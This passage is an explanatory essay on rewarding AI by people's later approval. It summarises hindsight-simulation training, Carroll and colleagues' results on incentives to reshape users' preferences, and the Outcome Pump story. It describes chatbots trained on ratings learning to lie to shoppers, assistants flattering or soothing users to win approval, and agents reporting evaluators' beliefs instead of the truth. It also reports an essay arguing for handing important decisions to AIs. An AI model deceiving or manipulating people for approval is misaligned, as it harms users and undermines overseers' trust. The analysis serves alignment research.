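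The durian is a problem for the refined prospective specification, which corrects a person's false beliefs before consulting their preferences, because some information comes only with the experience. But experiences large enough to matter often also change the person judging them. New parents learn what parenthood is like and also start to care about different things. When they say they are glad they had the child, we can't tell from that how much of the gladness comes from each.

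### What people learn from outcomes

Regret is the most familiar kind of judgement in hindsight. *Once bitten, twice shy*, a study of regret and later choices, distinguishes regret from disappointment. People feel disappointment when the same choice could have turned out better, and regret when a different choice would have. Regret is therefore more useful to an assistant trying to choose better next time, since disappointment may only reflect bad luck.

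O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014), in *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, tested whether regret helps people to learn. In four experiments, 326 children each chose one of two boxes and won a single token. The experimenter then opened the other box, which held ten. Children counted as feeling regret if they said this made them sadder but did not say so about a second pair of boxes with equal prizes. The next day they faced the same choices and could give up one token to switch. In the second and third experiments, with six- and seven-year-olds, 64 of the 99 children who had felt regret switched only for the pair with unequal prizes, compared with 28 of the 84 who had not. Neither age nor vocabulary explained the difference.

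The last experiment complicates this. The experimenter asked the children what was in each box before they chose again, and nearly all remembered. Of the 36 children who had felt regret, 35 then switched to the better box, as did 21 of the 24 who had not felt regret. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that regret helps by bringing the missed prize to mind without prompting. If so, the comparison with what else was available is the useful part, and a well-timed question can prompt it without the unhappiness.

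Adults look for the same comparison. *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment* tracked people's eyes as they chose between lotteries. When participants could see every result, they paid more attention to what the rejected lottery would have given them than to the other prizes in the lottery they chose. In both studies, though, the experimenters revealed what people had missed, which people usually don't find out outside a laboratory.

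In education, an early verdict can differ greatly from a later result. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random and requires them to take follow-on courses whether or not they liked the first one. Everyone in introductory calculus took the same exams, and each instructor marked one question, so none could raise their own class's grades by marking generously.

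Students gave higher ratings to instructors whose classes did well in the course itself. But on average, those instructors' students did worse in the more advanced courses, and instructors whose students did well in the advanced courses received lower ratings. The calculus instructor who ranked last for later achievement had the sixth-best student ratings.

An experiment in college physics suggests why students misjudge their own learning. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, researchers randomly assigned students to lectures or to classes in which they worked through the material actively. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less, because they took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. Over a semester, students can discover the value of the effort for themselves. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive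 Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, felt from the start that they learned more in active sessions, perhaps because experienced learners are better judges of their own progress.

These studies give stronger evidence against relying on early ratings than for relying on later approval. Carrell and West measured what students could do later, while a retrospective specification would rely on what students later thought of the instructor. People's hindsight also has errors of its own. Still, a student struggling with engineering has evidence about the calculus teaching that no student had when the calculus course ended.

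### Training on consequences instead of forecasts

Someone who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is in much the same position as those calculus students. If they asked for advice, its value depends on what happens when they follow it, so their rating is partly a forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore rewards a chatbot for making that forecast more optimistic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people or machines aim at it.

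Suppose a customer will accept only a television that plays 3D films, and no set in the shop does. On the scale that Liang and colleagues use, buying nothing is worth 0, buying a set without the required feature is worth −1, and buying the cheapest set that has it is worth 1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims that the cheapest set plays 3D films, the customer buys it expecting 1 but gets −1. If ratings follow expectations, the lie scores one point higher than the truth when the customer gives feedback at the end of the conversation, and one point lower when the feedback comes after delivery.

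The paper makes the difference exact. It writes the value to the person of what follows the conversation as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the person does, and r is the value of that step given the person's preferences θ. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The foresight value is the U that the person expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the U that the AI's world model predicts, a world model being a system that predicts what happens next.

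The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the customer's beliefs, without improving anything. If the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, the chatbot can't affect the model's prediction of whether the television plays 3D films. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the world model is inaccurate, since its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

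Their main theorem concerns how much of the aftermath a rater needs to see. Suppose the rater compares two histories after seeing N further steps of each, and is more likely to choose the better one the larger the difference between them. Let Δ be the true difference in value. The probability that the rater prefers the first history then lies between

σ(β(Δ − ε)) and σ(β(Δ + ε)), with ε = γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

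Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability; β measures how reliably the rater picks the better option; and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. As N grows, ε shrinks towards zero, and the feedback approaches that of someone who has seen everything that follows.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, a whole history can be worth at most 10. When N is 0, which Liang and colleagues equate with ordinary human feedback, ε is 9, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. ε falls to about 3.1 after ten steps and below 0.05 after fifty. The theorem covers only the error from stopping too early. It assumes that the rater sees the consequences correctly and judges all of them by the same θ.

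Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones in order to train a chatbot would be hard to defend. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. A simulated customer, who has one firm requirement and otherwise wants to pay little, consults the chatbots of two shops. Each chatbot can see the features of three products, and the customer can't.
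2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The world model reveals how the purchase turned out. Under "partial hindsight" the customer receives only limited information of this kind, as a real buyer would, and under "oracle hindsight" the customer receives all of it.
4. The customer then chooses the shop that gave better service, and the researchers train the chatbot on many such choices.

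Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, served as both the customer and the world model, and smaller Llama models as the chatbots. The researchers built versions for shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses, each with 10,000 training comparisons.

In the shopping version, one chatbot was trained on feedback from the end of the conversation. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value to the customer fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the value rose to 0.18, so a shop that looked only at ratings would have chosen the first chatbot. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, less accurately, the value was still 0.12. The same pattern appeared with restaurants and courses.

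Two hundred people then tried the shopping task with chatbots trained in each way. Each person received a product requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
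|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. Once they knew it, the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the second's barely changed. The study used only ten scenarios, lasted about five minutes per person and involved no real purchases, but the differences are large. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with groups of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and its choice of shop matched the majority's in all ten.

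Although both kinds of training involved only shopping, training on hindsight also improved performance on other tasks. On tests of whether a model makes things up, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training on hindsight.

### What simulated hindsight leaves out

Liang and colleagues report a failure of their own method. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Option A had them for $950 and option B had them for $770, while the listing for option C, at $584, didn't specify whether its racks were adjustable. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight wrongly told the customer that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A, which did have adjustable racks, and so had no reason to complain. The customer would have regretted the purchase only after seeing option B's listing, which partial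 hindsight doesn't include.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why such gaps matter more as systems improve. It considers an agent trained with an evaluator's feedback on whether its answers are true. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent ends up reporting what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. Hindsight helps by letting the evaluator see facts that were hidden during the conversation. But where some facts stay hidden, as option B did, the evaluator's mistakes remain predictable and a capable chatbot can learn them. Even an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training leaves some risk if they would make mistakes under other conditions.

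More complete simulations could close these gaps, but they wouldn't help when the conversation changes what the evaluator wants. The formula for U uses the same preferences θ before, during and after the conversation. The human study also fixed preferences, because the researchers told each participant what to require. Ordinary shoppers have no such instructions, and a chatbot might persuade one of them that 3D films are a gimmick and that a slim frame matters more. The shopper buys a slim television, learns everything about it and the alternatives, and approves. Even with perfect hindsight, the shopper would give the chatbot the highest rating, and the chatbot wouldn't have had to lie to get it.

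This may be good advice, but the method can't be used to determine whether it is, because it supplies missing information and the shopper isn't missing any. Carroll and colleagues argue that training methods can, by assuming fixed preferences, implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Hindsight simulation is good at correcting false expectations, but it also assumes that preferences are fixed.

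### The regret button

A designer could use only part of the person's later judgement, by penalising the AI whenever the person regrets what it did. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a device that works like this, called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind, only a small time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome its user specified occurs. The user can make some outcomes more likely by giving them a lower chance of a reset.

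In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The user sets the Pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to be reset, which should keep the Pump from doing anything the user would badly regret. But when the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it.

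The button itself makes the fatal beam likely, because it can trigger a reset only if the user lives to press it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the user lives to press the button in 999 of every 1,000 futures with the explosion, and that a beam kills them first in the remaining one. Suppose also that a future with a press escapes resetting once in 10,000 times, and that one without a press always escapes. Among the futures that escape, there are then only about 0.1 with a press for every one in which the user dies. The resets have raised the chance of the fatal accident from 1 in 1,000 to about 10 in 11.

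The penalty has some use, because it also favours futures in which a firefighter carries the mother out. But it can't distinguish a satisfied user from one who can't object, or who never finds out what went wrong, as with the dishwasher. It would also miss a user who has come to like something they would once have hated. In a later retelling, *value is complex and fragile*, the button rolls back time and lets the user try again. This is a real improvement, but only for a user who is alive and knows what happened. A Pump that described the explosion and waited for permission would have avoided both deaths.

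Requiring endorsement is safer than penalising regret, because a dead user can't approve of anything. A Pump built on that rule would have to keep its user alive, informed enough to give an opinion, and willing to approve. It could meet the last condition by rescuing the user's mother, or by selecting futures in which the user no longer minds losing her.

The essay's main point, which Yudkowsky restated in a 2024 note, is that human values are too complex to fit into a short wish. If the user forbids explosions, for example, the mother falls from a window instead. This is also one of the better arguments for hindsight, because nobody could list in advance every way a rescue could go wrong, but anyone who saw the mother thrown into the air would know at once that this one had.

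### Moral progress

People can know the relevant facts and still make moral mistakes. A slave owner could see what slavery did to people and still think it permissible. Most people now regard abolition as an improvement, including many whose ancestors would have voted against it. An AI that served a slave-owning society's preferences well would have helped keep slavery going.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that nearly every past society made moral errors that now look terrible, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make none. Most people disregard the suffering of wild animals without ever having considered it, and this may be one such error. Another may be neglecting the possible suffering of digital minds, which could one day far outnumber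 people.

The essay also argues that locking in present values would lose an enormous amount of value, because small differences in moral theory have large effects when a civilisation has vast resources. For example, two theories disagree about how many people there should be. On the total view, a population is better the more welfare it contains. On a critical-level view, an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. If creating huge numbers of barely good lives maximises total welfare, the ideal future on a critical-level view might have only about 1% of the value possible on the total view, and the ideal future on the total view might be worse than nothing on a critical-level view. A society that settled the question too early could therefore lose nearly all the value available, whichever theory is right.

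Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of one run on the correct theory, if there is one. A world that nobody guided by any moral view would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so under 1% of the value of the best world. These rough guesses depend on the idea that value grows with the number of good lives. If a modest, decent future already achieves most of what matters, keeping today's values would lose far less.

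Part of the argument doesn't depend on such numbers. If you are about to drink something poisoned that you would refuse if you knew, you have a reason not to drink it now, whatever you currently want. Bentham's Bulldog argues that, in the same way, if further moral reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you already have a reason to pursue it. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because refusing the poison serves a wish you already have, to stay alive, while reflection might lead you to give up a wish you now hold dear. An environmentalist who cares about forests, and not about whatever turns out to be best, may see no reason to defer to a self who has stopped caring about forests.

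Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will drift a long way over long periods unless somebody fixes them in place, so the environmentalist can't expect a future with today's values anyway. Without deliberate reflection, the values that last will tend to be the ones that spread most efficiently. This is a good argument against complacency, but it is an equal problem for simply telling an AI to serve what people would endorse afterwards. People whose values had drifted this way would presumably approve of the results, so an AI that served their approval would have no reason to prefer reflection to drift.

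People also might not approve of moral progress if an AI brought it about. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that most people would care much if a superintelligent AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was a serious problem. If an AI acted on that conclusion anyway, the people it served might disapprove even if it was right. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes giving most important decisions to AIs that have proved themselves good at moral philosophy, and calls handing over to an AI after arbitrary reflection potentially disastrous. This argument supports idealized endorsement, meaning what people would endorse after reflection under stated good conditions, more than it supports whatever they happen to endorse later.

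A defender of current preferences can accept much of this. Many people already want to find out if they are wrong, and Bentham's Bulldog observes that most would oppose locking in today's values even though they expect to disagree with their descendants. An AI that served those wishes would leave room for moral progress without waiting for anyone's later approval, but it would still need some way to recognise progress. Keswani and colleagues write that alignment should ideally account for "legitimate" changes in moral reasoning. People may approve of a change they have undergone even if it was not legitimate.

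## Why rewarding later approval rewards changing the person

Whether someone approves of what an AI has done depends on what happened and on the standards they judge it by. Alice will think better of a year with her assistant if the year went well, and also if she has become easier to please. The main argument against retrospective specifications, which reward such approval, adds three steps:

1. The AI's actions can change both the world and the person's standards.
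2. In some situations, changing the standards gains more approval for the same effort than improving the world does.
3. An AI that is good enough at finding whatever scores best will, in those situations, change the standards.

The extreme case is brainwashing, which replaces the standards a person judges by so that they approve.

The second step is an empirical claim that doesn't always hold. If a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks and the shop has one, selling it to them is easier than talking them out of the racks. But persuading Alice to worry less is easier than getting her to eat well for years. Kanwal and Tran review research on how making a choice changes what people value, which happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Standards are therefore probably easiest to change when people have barely formed a view, as with Ruth and the copy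 of her father. Hindsight also seemed most useful in those cases.

The third step depends on how strong the AI is. Suppose the first hour a week an assistant spends improving Alice's life adds 10 points of approval, the second adds 6, the third adds 3, and later hours add less. An hour spent softening her standards always adds 4. To maximize approval, an assistant with two hours a week spends both improving her life, while one with twenty spends two on her life and eighteen on her standards. A weak system's good record is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same objective would behave.

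### No malice, lies or plan required

An AI can change someone's preferences without saying anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onion deliveries and one plate delivery. At first, the person enjoys delivering only plates, but people in this version come to like whatever they do, and a single onion delivery moves their taste halfway towards onions. Someone who loves delivering onions has three deliveries to enjoy in each soup, compared with one for someone who loves delivering plates. A robot that maximises the person's enjoyment can therefore gain by standing in front of the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions, because the person ends up enjoying the game more.

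An assistant that talks can do the same with true statements. It can tell Alice that one burger makes little difference, that stress is also bad for her and that plenty of people with her condition live to old age. She could check each statement and find it correct, but her standards would change because of which truths she heard and how often.

A system can learn to change its users without planning to. Suppose an assistant responds to users' worries with reminders of their goals half the time and reassurance the other half, and users approve of 50% of the reminders and 70% of the reassurances. Training that reinforces approved responses will shift the assistant towards reassurance, even if nothing inside it represents users' standards or an aim of changing them. If reassurance also makes users easier to please, and the training data include their later ratings, training will reinforce that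 effect too.

A system can learn to influence people over the long term in this way even if it considers only its next action. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that predicts how long a viewing session will last after each possible video and shows the video with the longest prediction. Its developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions. If the predictions are accurate and conditions stay the same, the system eventually chooses the videos that a long-range planner would choose. These could include videos that lengthen the session mainly by changing what the viewer wants to watch next.

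For this reason, the test for an influence incentive, which compares every best policy with the inaction baseline, doesn't mention intention. In symbols, Carroll and colleagues require that

P(ξ | π*) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

for every optimal policy π*. Here ξ is the sequence of cognitive states that the person passes through, P gives the probabilities of the possible sequences under a policy, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Some earlier definitions count only cases in which the system gains by controlling the person's preferences. This one also counts side effects. If developers rewarded a system only for acting unpredictably, and its random behaviour happened to change people, the objective would have an influence incentive.

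The definition covers good influence as well as bad. A tutor has an influence incentive if every successful method leaves pupils fonder of mathematics. The definition is also strict, because no incentive exists if at least one optimal policy leaves the person's development unchanged, even when training finds a different policy.

### Three steps with Bob

Carroll and colleagues compare two objectives that give weight to the person's changed standards. The real-time objective scores each step by the standards the person has when it happens. The AI maximises the expected value of

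Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over the steps from t = 0 to H − 1, and H is the horizon. It seems a natural choice, because the person living through a moment is surely the one to judge it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise total clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that point.

The final-reward objective, the formal version of the retrospective specification, uses the person's standards at the end instead:

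Σ Rθ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Showing Bob conspiracy content three times scores −300 by his initial standards and +300 by his final ones. Judging each showing by his standards at the time gives a total of +100. The first showing scores −100, because Bob is still in his natural state, and the other two score +100 each.

Counting inaction as worth nothing keeps this arithmetic simple, but Carroll and colleagues use other figures. They print them for a second example with the same mathematical structure, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. Applied to Bob, they make each step of being left alone worth +10 by his natural standards and −100 by his influenced ones. The totals over three steps are then:

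| What the system does | By Bob's initial standards | By his standards at each moment | By his final standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the content every time | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| Shows it once, then stops | −80 | −190 | −80 |
| Never shows it | +30 | +30 | +30 |

Always showing Bob the content and never showing it rank in the same order as they did with zeros. Leaving Bob alone scores higher only under his initial standards. The middle row shows why a system under the real-time objective wouldn't stop after one showing. By then Bob wants the content and scores its absence at −100, so withholding it scores lower than it did before the system started.

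Under the real-time objective, later exposures have to make up for the reward lost on Bob's first, unwilling one. Over two steps, showing the content twice is worth 0 and never showing it is worth 20, so the system doesn't show it. Over three or more steps, the system shows him the content.

The final-reward objective has no such penalty, and influencing Bob is optimal even over a single step. If the system shows Bob the content once, he ends up influenced and scores that action at +100. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural state and scores that at +10. The −100 that natural Bob would give to being shown the content is never counted, because showing it changes his state before he scores it.

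These objectives can reward influence that the person would not choose either before or after being changed. Suppose interference moves the person in the earlier example from the first state, where they score inaction at 5 and interference at 0, to the second, where they score them at 25 and 20. Leaving the person alone for three steps earns 15. Carroll and colleagues show that the real-time objective is maximised by interfering at every step except the last, which here earns 45. The final-reward objective is maximised by leaving the person alone for two steps and interfering on the third, because the changed person then scores the whole history at 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. Both the original and the changed person score interference below inaction, so that last act raises the total only by changing the person who does the scoring.

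A defender of the real-time objective could object that the example's scores are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad for Bob, his natural self should have scored it far enough below −100 to outweigh any later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues reply that if natural Bob can set his score in response to influenced Bob's, influenced Bob can raise his own in return, and neither has a reason to stop. The real-time objective also relies on adding the two Bobs' scores together, which is disputed. The final-reward objective doesn't add them within one history, but it has the same difficulty when it compares a history that ends with one Bob to a history that ends with the other.

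### Long horizons

Bob's case might look like a product of convenient figures. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the real-time objective, for problems that meet these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.
- The person has two possible cognitive states, an original one and a changed one, and starts in the original.
- Only a particular action, in a situation the AI can reach, changes the person, and the change is permanent.

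The real-time objective scores each step by the person's standards at the time. Suppose that, after the person has been changed, some policy earns a higher average reward per step over an unlimited future than the best average the AI can achieve without ever changing the person. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy under this objective changes the person.

The proof constructs a policy under which the AI takes the quickest route to the situation in which it can change the person, makes the change and then follows the better policy. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost on the way is also fixed. The advantage afterwards grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, so it eventually exceeds that loss, however large. Because the problem is finite, there is some horizon long enough for this policy to beat every policy that leaves the person alone.

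For example, if changing someone loses the AI 1,000 points in total and gains it 2 points per step, the gains make up for the loss after 500 steps. A companion app that exchanges fifty messages a day with its user would reach 500 steps in ten days.

The theorem's conditions are narrow in some respects, since real people change by themselves and sometimes change back. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone, though the system can prevent this by never leaving him alone. The condition on averages is easier to meet, since it requires only that the changed person be somewhat easier to satisfy in the long run. It makes no difference whether the change is an education or an addiction. Shortening the horizon removes only some of these incentives, and Bob's single step shows that the final-reward objective may not need a long horizon.

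### Ordinary training on human ratings

Ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective because raters judge an answer after reading it, though no company sets out to maximise the approval of people it has changed. In making this comparison, Carroll and colleagues treat each fragment of text the model produces as one step and assume that the rater comes to every answer in the same frame of mind. An answer that wins the rater over can therefore score as well as one that deserves a high rating. Training may reward flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts along with accuracy and clarity.

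Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change, since reading an answer mostly changes someone's opinion of that answer compared with others. The likeness is closer when the user is the rater and gives the whole conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. If the user instead rates each reply as it arrives, training is more like the real-time objective.

In much of current training, however, the rater never uses the answer, so the direct incentive is to influence the rater rather than the people who will later talk to the model. This gives users some protection, because a rater who reads a transcript of the assistant soothing Alice has not spent a year being soothed and may object on her behalf. Under a strictly retrospective specification, only Alice judges the assistant, so there is no outside rater to object.

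But raters can object only to what they see, and one evening's conversation may look kind and sensible even if a year of such conversations would not. A model that has learned how to win raters' approval may also use those methods on users, who are much like raters, though experiments are needed to show how far this carries over. Developers also combine ratings from many people in many moods into one reward model, whose standards may match nobody's, so it no longer corresponds neatly to any single objective. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture to create incentives to influence people too, unless it happens to balance the judgements that went into it correctly.

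Developers could also score outcomes instead of approval. *Position* (2026), which calls for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, observes that a system can game a rater by producing whatever the rater rewards, but cannot improve an outcome by flattery alone. If developers score Alice's assistant by her blood pressure, soothing her raises its score only if her blood pressure falls. The system can still exploit differences between the outcome and its measurement, for instance by getting her to rest before each reading, but it has less room to game the score than if it were scored on her approval.

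This works well where people can agree beforehand on the outcome that matters. In Alice's case, someone has to decide that blood pressure matters more than contentment. If she decides at the start, the developers have adopted a prospective specification, with the problems that brings. If they wait to see which outcome she comes to care about, the assistant can influence that choice.

### A society that AI helps to shape

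The same model can describe a society if each reward function represents its collective preferences at some time. Kanwal and Tran argue that digital platforms shape those preferences more by determining which people and ideas each person encounters than by direct persuasion. In one study they cite, simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network. This changed who interacted with whom and increased cooperation overall. Most people would welcome that result, but even very simple AI was enough to produce it.

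Suppose that AI systems follow a society's values as they stand each year, and that their behaviour affects its values the next year. "Follow human values" then describes a target that the systems themselves help to change. A society that cares about privacy might get systems that protect it, grow used to having it and keep caring about it. If a few years of convenient sharing weakened that concern, the same society might get systems that share everything, and soon find privacy an odd thing to want. The systems follow human values in both cases, so the instruction gives no reason to prefer one future to the other.

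People can approve of each step in a process without approving of where it leads. Suppose a society's outlook consists of its answers to 100 moral questions, and each generation is content for the next to change one answer. After 60 generations, 60 answers may be different. Every generation approved of the change it saw, but the first might have rejected the result. Very persuasive AI, or drugs that alter what people want, could compress such a sequence into a few years. Fixing today's answers would stop the drift, but it would also lock in any that are wrong.

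Societies have always formed their children's values without a fixed target, and people are generally glad that some of the results would have shocked their ancestors. AI under a retrospective specification, by contrast, searches for whatever raises approval, and widely used systems can push many societies in the same direction at once. *Position* warns of this as a structural risk, in which the same distortions, deployed everywhere, could slowly wear down a shared sense of reality and the capacity for moral change. If many societies changed together, there would also be fewer people outside the change who could object, as the reader of Alice's transcript can.

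### Would a well-meaning AI do this?

A common response is that a well-meaning AI would do none of these things, because it would understand that Alice never asked to become easy to please.

The objection depends on what "well-meaning" means. If a well-meaning AI only has to sincerely want Alice to end up endorsing what it did, then the assistant that soothed her meant well and succeeded. If it must also refuse to get her endorsement by illegitimate means, it needs a way to tell which means are illegitimate. The retrospective specification was supposed to set the standard for serving her well, but it doesn't make that distinction, because it counts her endorsement however the AI obtained it.

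Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch when her personal trainer nudges her to exercise, and she scores the nudge at −100. Once it has energised her, she scores it at +100 and wants more nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Bob's scores are the same. Some people would think the trainer should leave Diana in peace, but few would call it a brainwasher, and hardly anyone would defend converting Bob. An AI that goes by the scores has to treat the two cases alike. To treat them differently, it would need to know something the scores don't include, either about exercise and conspiracy theories or about how each change came about.

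Someone could grant this and make a better objection, that a capable AI will recognise manipulation anyway. Modern systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people recognise many cases of manipulation without a definition. Carroll and colleagues themselves observe that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone who is changing. That is a fair reason for hope about actual assistants, but it doesn't defend the retrospective specification. The AI would be relying on its sense of what manipulation is to restrain itself, and that sense would have to overrule later approval whenever the two conflicted.

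Respect for current norms might not restrain a strong optimiser. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay about AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones, considers a system that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect their preferences and social norms. The wish for pleasure alone might lead it to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Respect for norms rules that out today, but the system could shift the norms gradually, without intending to, until something like the heroin became acceptable. It would never have to break a norm that people still held. The essay leaves open whether this would happen, but doubts that respect for norms is a dependable safeguard when the AI can also change them.

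Kanwal and Tran point out that some well-meant attempts to change people are widely accepted, such as schools teaching tolerance and public health campaigns trying to change people's taste for smoking. An AI that had learned from these examples could conclude that Alice's guilt about food was harming her more than the food was, and that soothing her was a kind of treatment. For some people in her position, that would be true. The AI couldn't tell from her later approval whether she was one of them, because she would approve either way.

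## Requiring approval from both the present and the later self

The Alice whom the assistant soothed approves of what it did, while the Alice who asked for help might have been horrified. An assistant that needed approval from both could not have soothed her. In the simplest version of this idea, the AI scores each plan twice, once by the person's present standards and once by the standards they would have at the end. It then picks the plan whose lower score is highest. In the notation used for Bob, it maximises

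min( Σ Rθ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), Σ Rθ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ).

The first sum is the prospective specification's score, and the second is the final-reward objective's.

Suppose again that Bob starts in his natural state, and that each step of being left alone is worth +10 by his natural standards and −100 by his influenced ones. Over three steps, the scores are:

| What the system does | By Bob's present standards | By Bob's final standards | Lower score |
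|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the content every time | −300 | +300 | −300 |
| Shows it once, then stops | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| Never shows it | +30 | +30 | +30 |

The system leaves Bob alone, because influenced Bob's enthusiasm can't make up for natural Bob's objection.

Bob does worse if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts interacting with him. Showing him the content every time scores +300 by both his present and his final standards, while leaving him alone scores −300 by his present standards. Both of the approvals the system needs therefore come from an already influenced Bob, and it keeps showing him the content, as it would under a prospective specification.

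### Changes the present self would refuse

The rule can also block good changes. Suppose an AI tutor could teach a boy called Omar to enjoy mathematics. He now scores a year of tutoring at −20 and a year without it at 0, but after the tutoring he would score the tutored year at +80. The lower of his present and later scores is −20 with tutoring and 0 without it, so the tutor leaves him alone, however high his later score for the tutoring would be.

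Omar's −20 may leave out something he already wants. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and a boy who hates algebra may still want to be an engineer. If his present score took that into account, it might be positive. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes someone who welcomes a change in his own values. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more and expects that spending time with his friend Gail will have this effect. An assistant that needed approval from both the present and the later Giang could encourage the friendship. Omar's tutor has a problem only if Omar still dislikes the tutoring after considering everything he now cares about, as some pupils do.

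The rule also depends on comparing one self's scores with the other's. Suppose the present self scores plan A at 6 and plan B at 10, while the later self scores A at 40 and B at 8. The lower score is 6 for A and 8 for B, so the AI picks B. If we halve all the later self's scores, which changes only the units, the lower score is still 6 for A but falls to 4 for B, so the AI picks A.

### A different person who also approves

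A more worrying failure can occur when both approvals are sincere. Suppose Alice's assistant suggests a well-paid job in a small, close-knit town, and she scores the idea at 8. Three years after moving, she has dropped her old friends and the political convictions she once thought central to her life, and she scores the move at 9. If she would score staying at 7, both now and after three years of staying, the assistant recommends the move. Alice approved it without knowing how it would change her, and afterwards she doesn't regard the change as a loss.

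The assistant could describe the later Alice to the present Alice before asking her for a score. That would help if its prediction was accurate and she could understand what the change would mean. But it could describe the same person as "settled and at peace" or as "out of touch with everyone she used to love", and her answer might depend on which description it used.

A more cautious version of the rule restricts the search. The AI predicts what Alice would do over a limited period if the AI did not exist, considers a fixed number of small variations, and reports the one whose lower score is highest. Alice then decides whether to follow the advice. An AI that compares twenty plans instead of twenty million is less likely to find one that appeals to her only because she has missed something. But if she consults it every month, the changes can add up, because each month's advice partly shapes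 the next month's "present Alice".

Sometimes no option has both selves' approval. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. The novel would meet her current literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had. A rule that strictly required both approvals would therefore forbid both options.

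*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the same problem for governments that steer citizens' choices without removing any options. One proposed test of such a nudge is whether people would approve of it afterwards. Also requiring their approval beforehand would stop the government from relying on approval that the nudge itself produced, but Pettigrew argues that this amended test still fails.

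### A veto for every reachable self

Carroll and colleagues propose a condition called unambiguous desirability, which extends before-and-after approval to policies with many steps. Write EUθ(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π when the standards θ score every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where π_noop is again the policy of doing nothing, and Θ contains every cognitive state that the person could reach under some policy.

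This condition differs from the lower-score rule in two ways. Each self compares the policy only with its own score for inaction, so changing one self's units doesn't affect the result. The condition also gives a veto to selves that the policy would not produce. If Alice could stay near her friends, the Alice who would have stayed can veto the move, even though she will never exist if it goes ahead.

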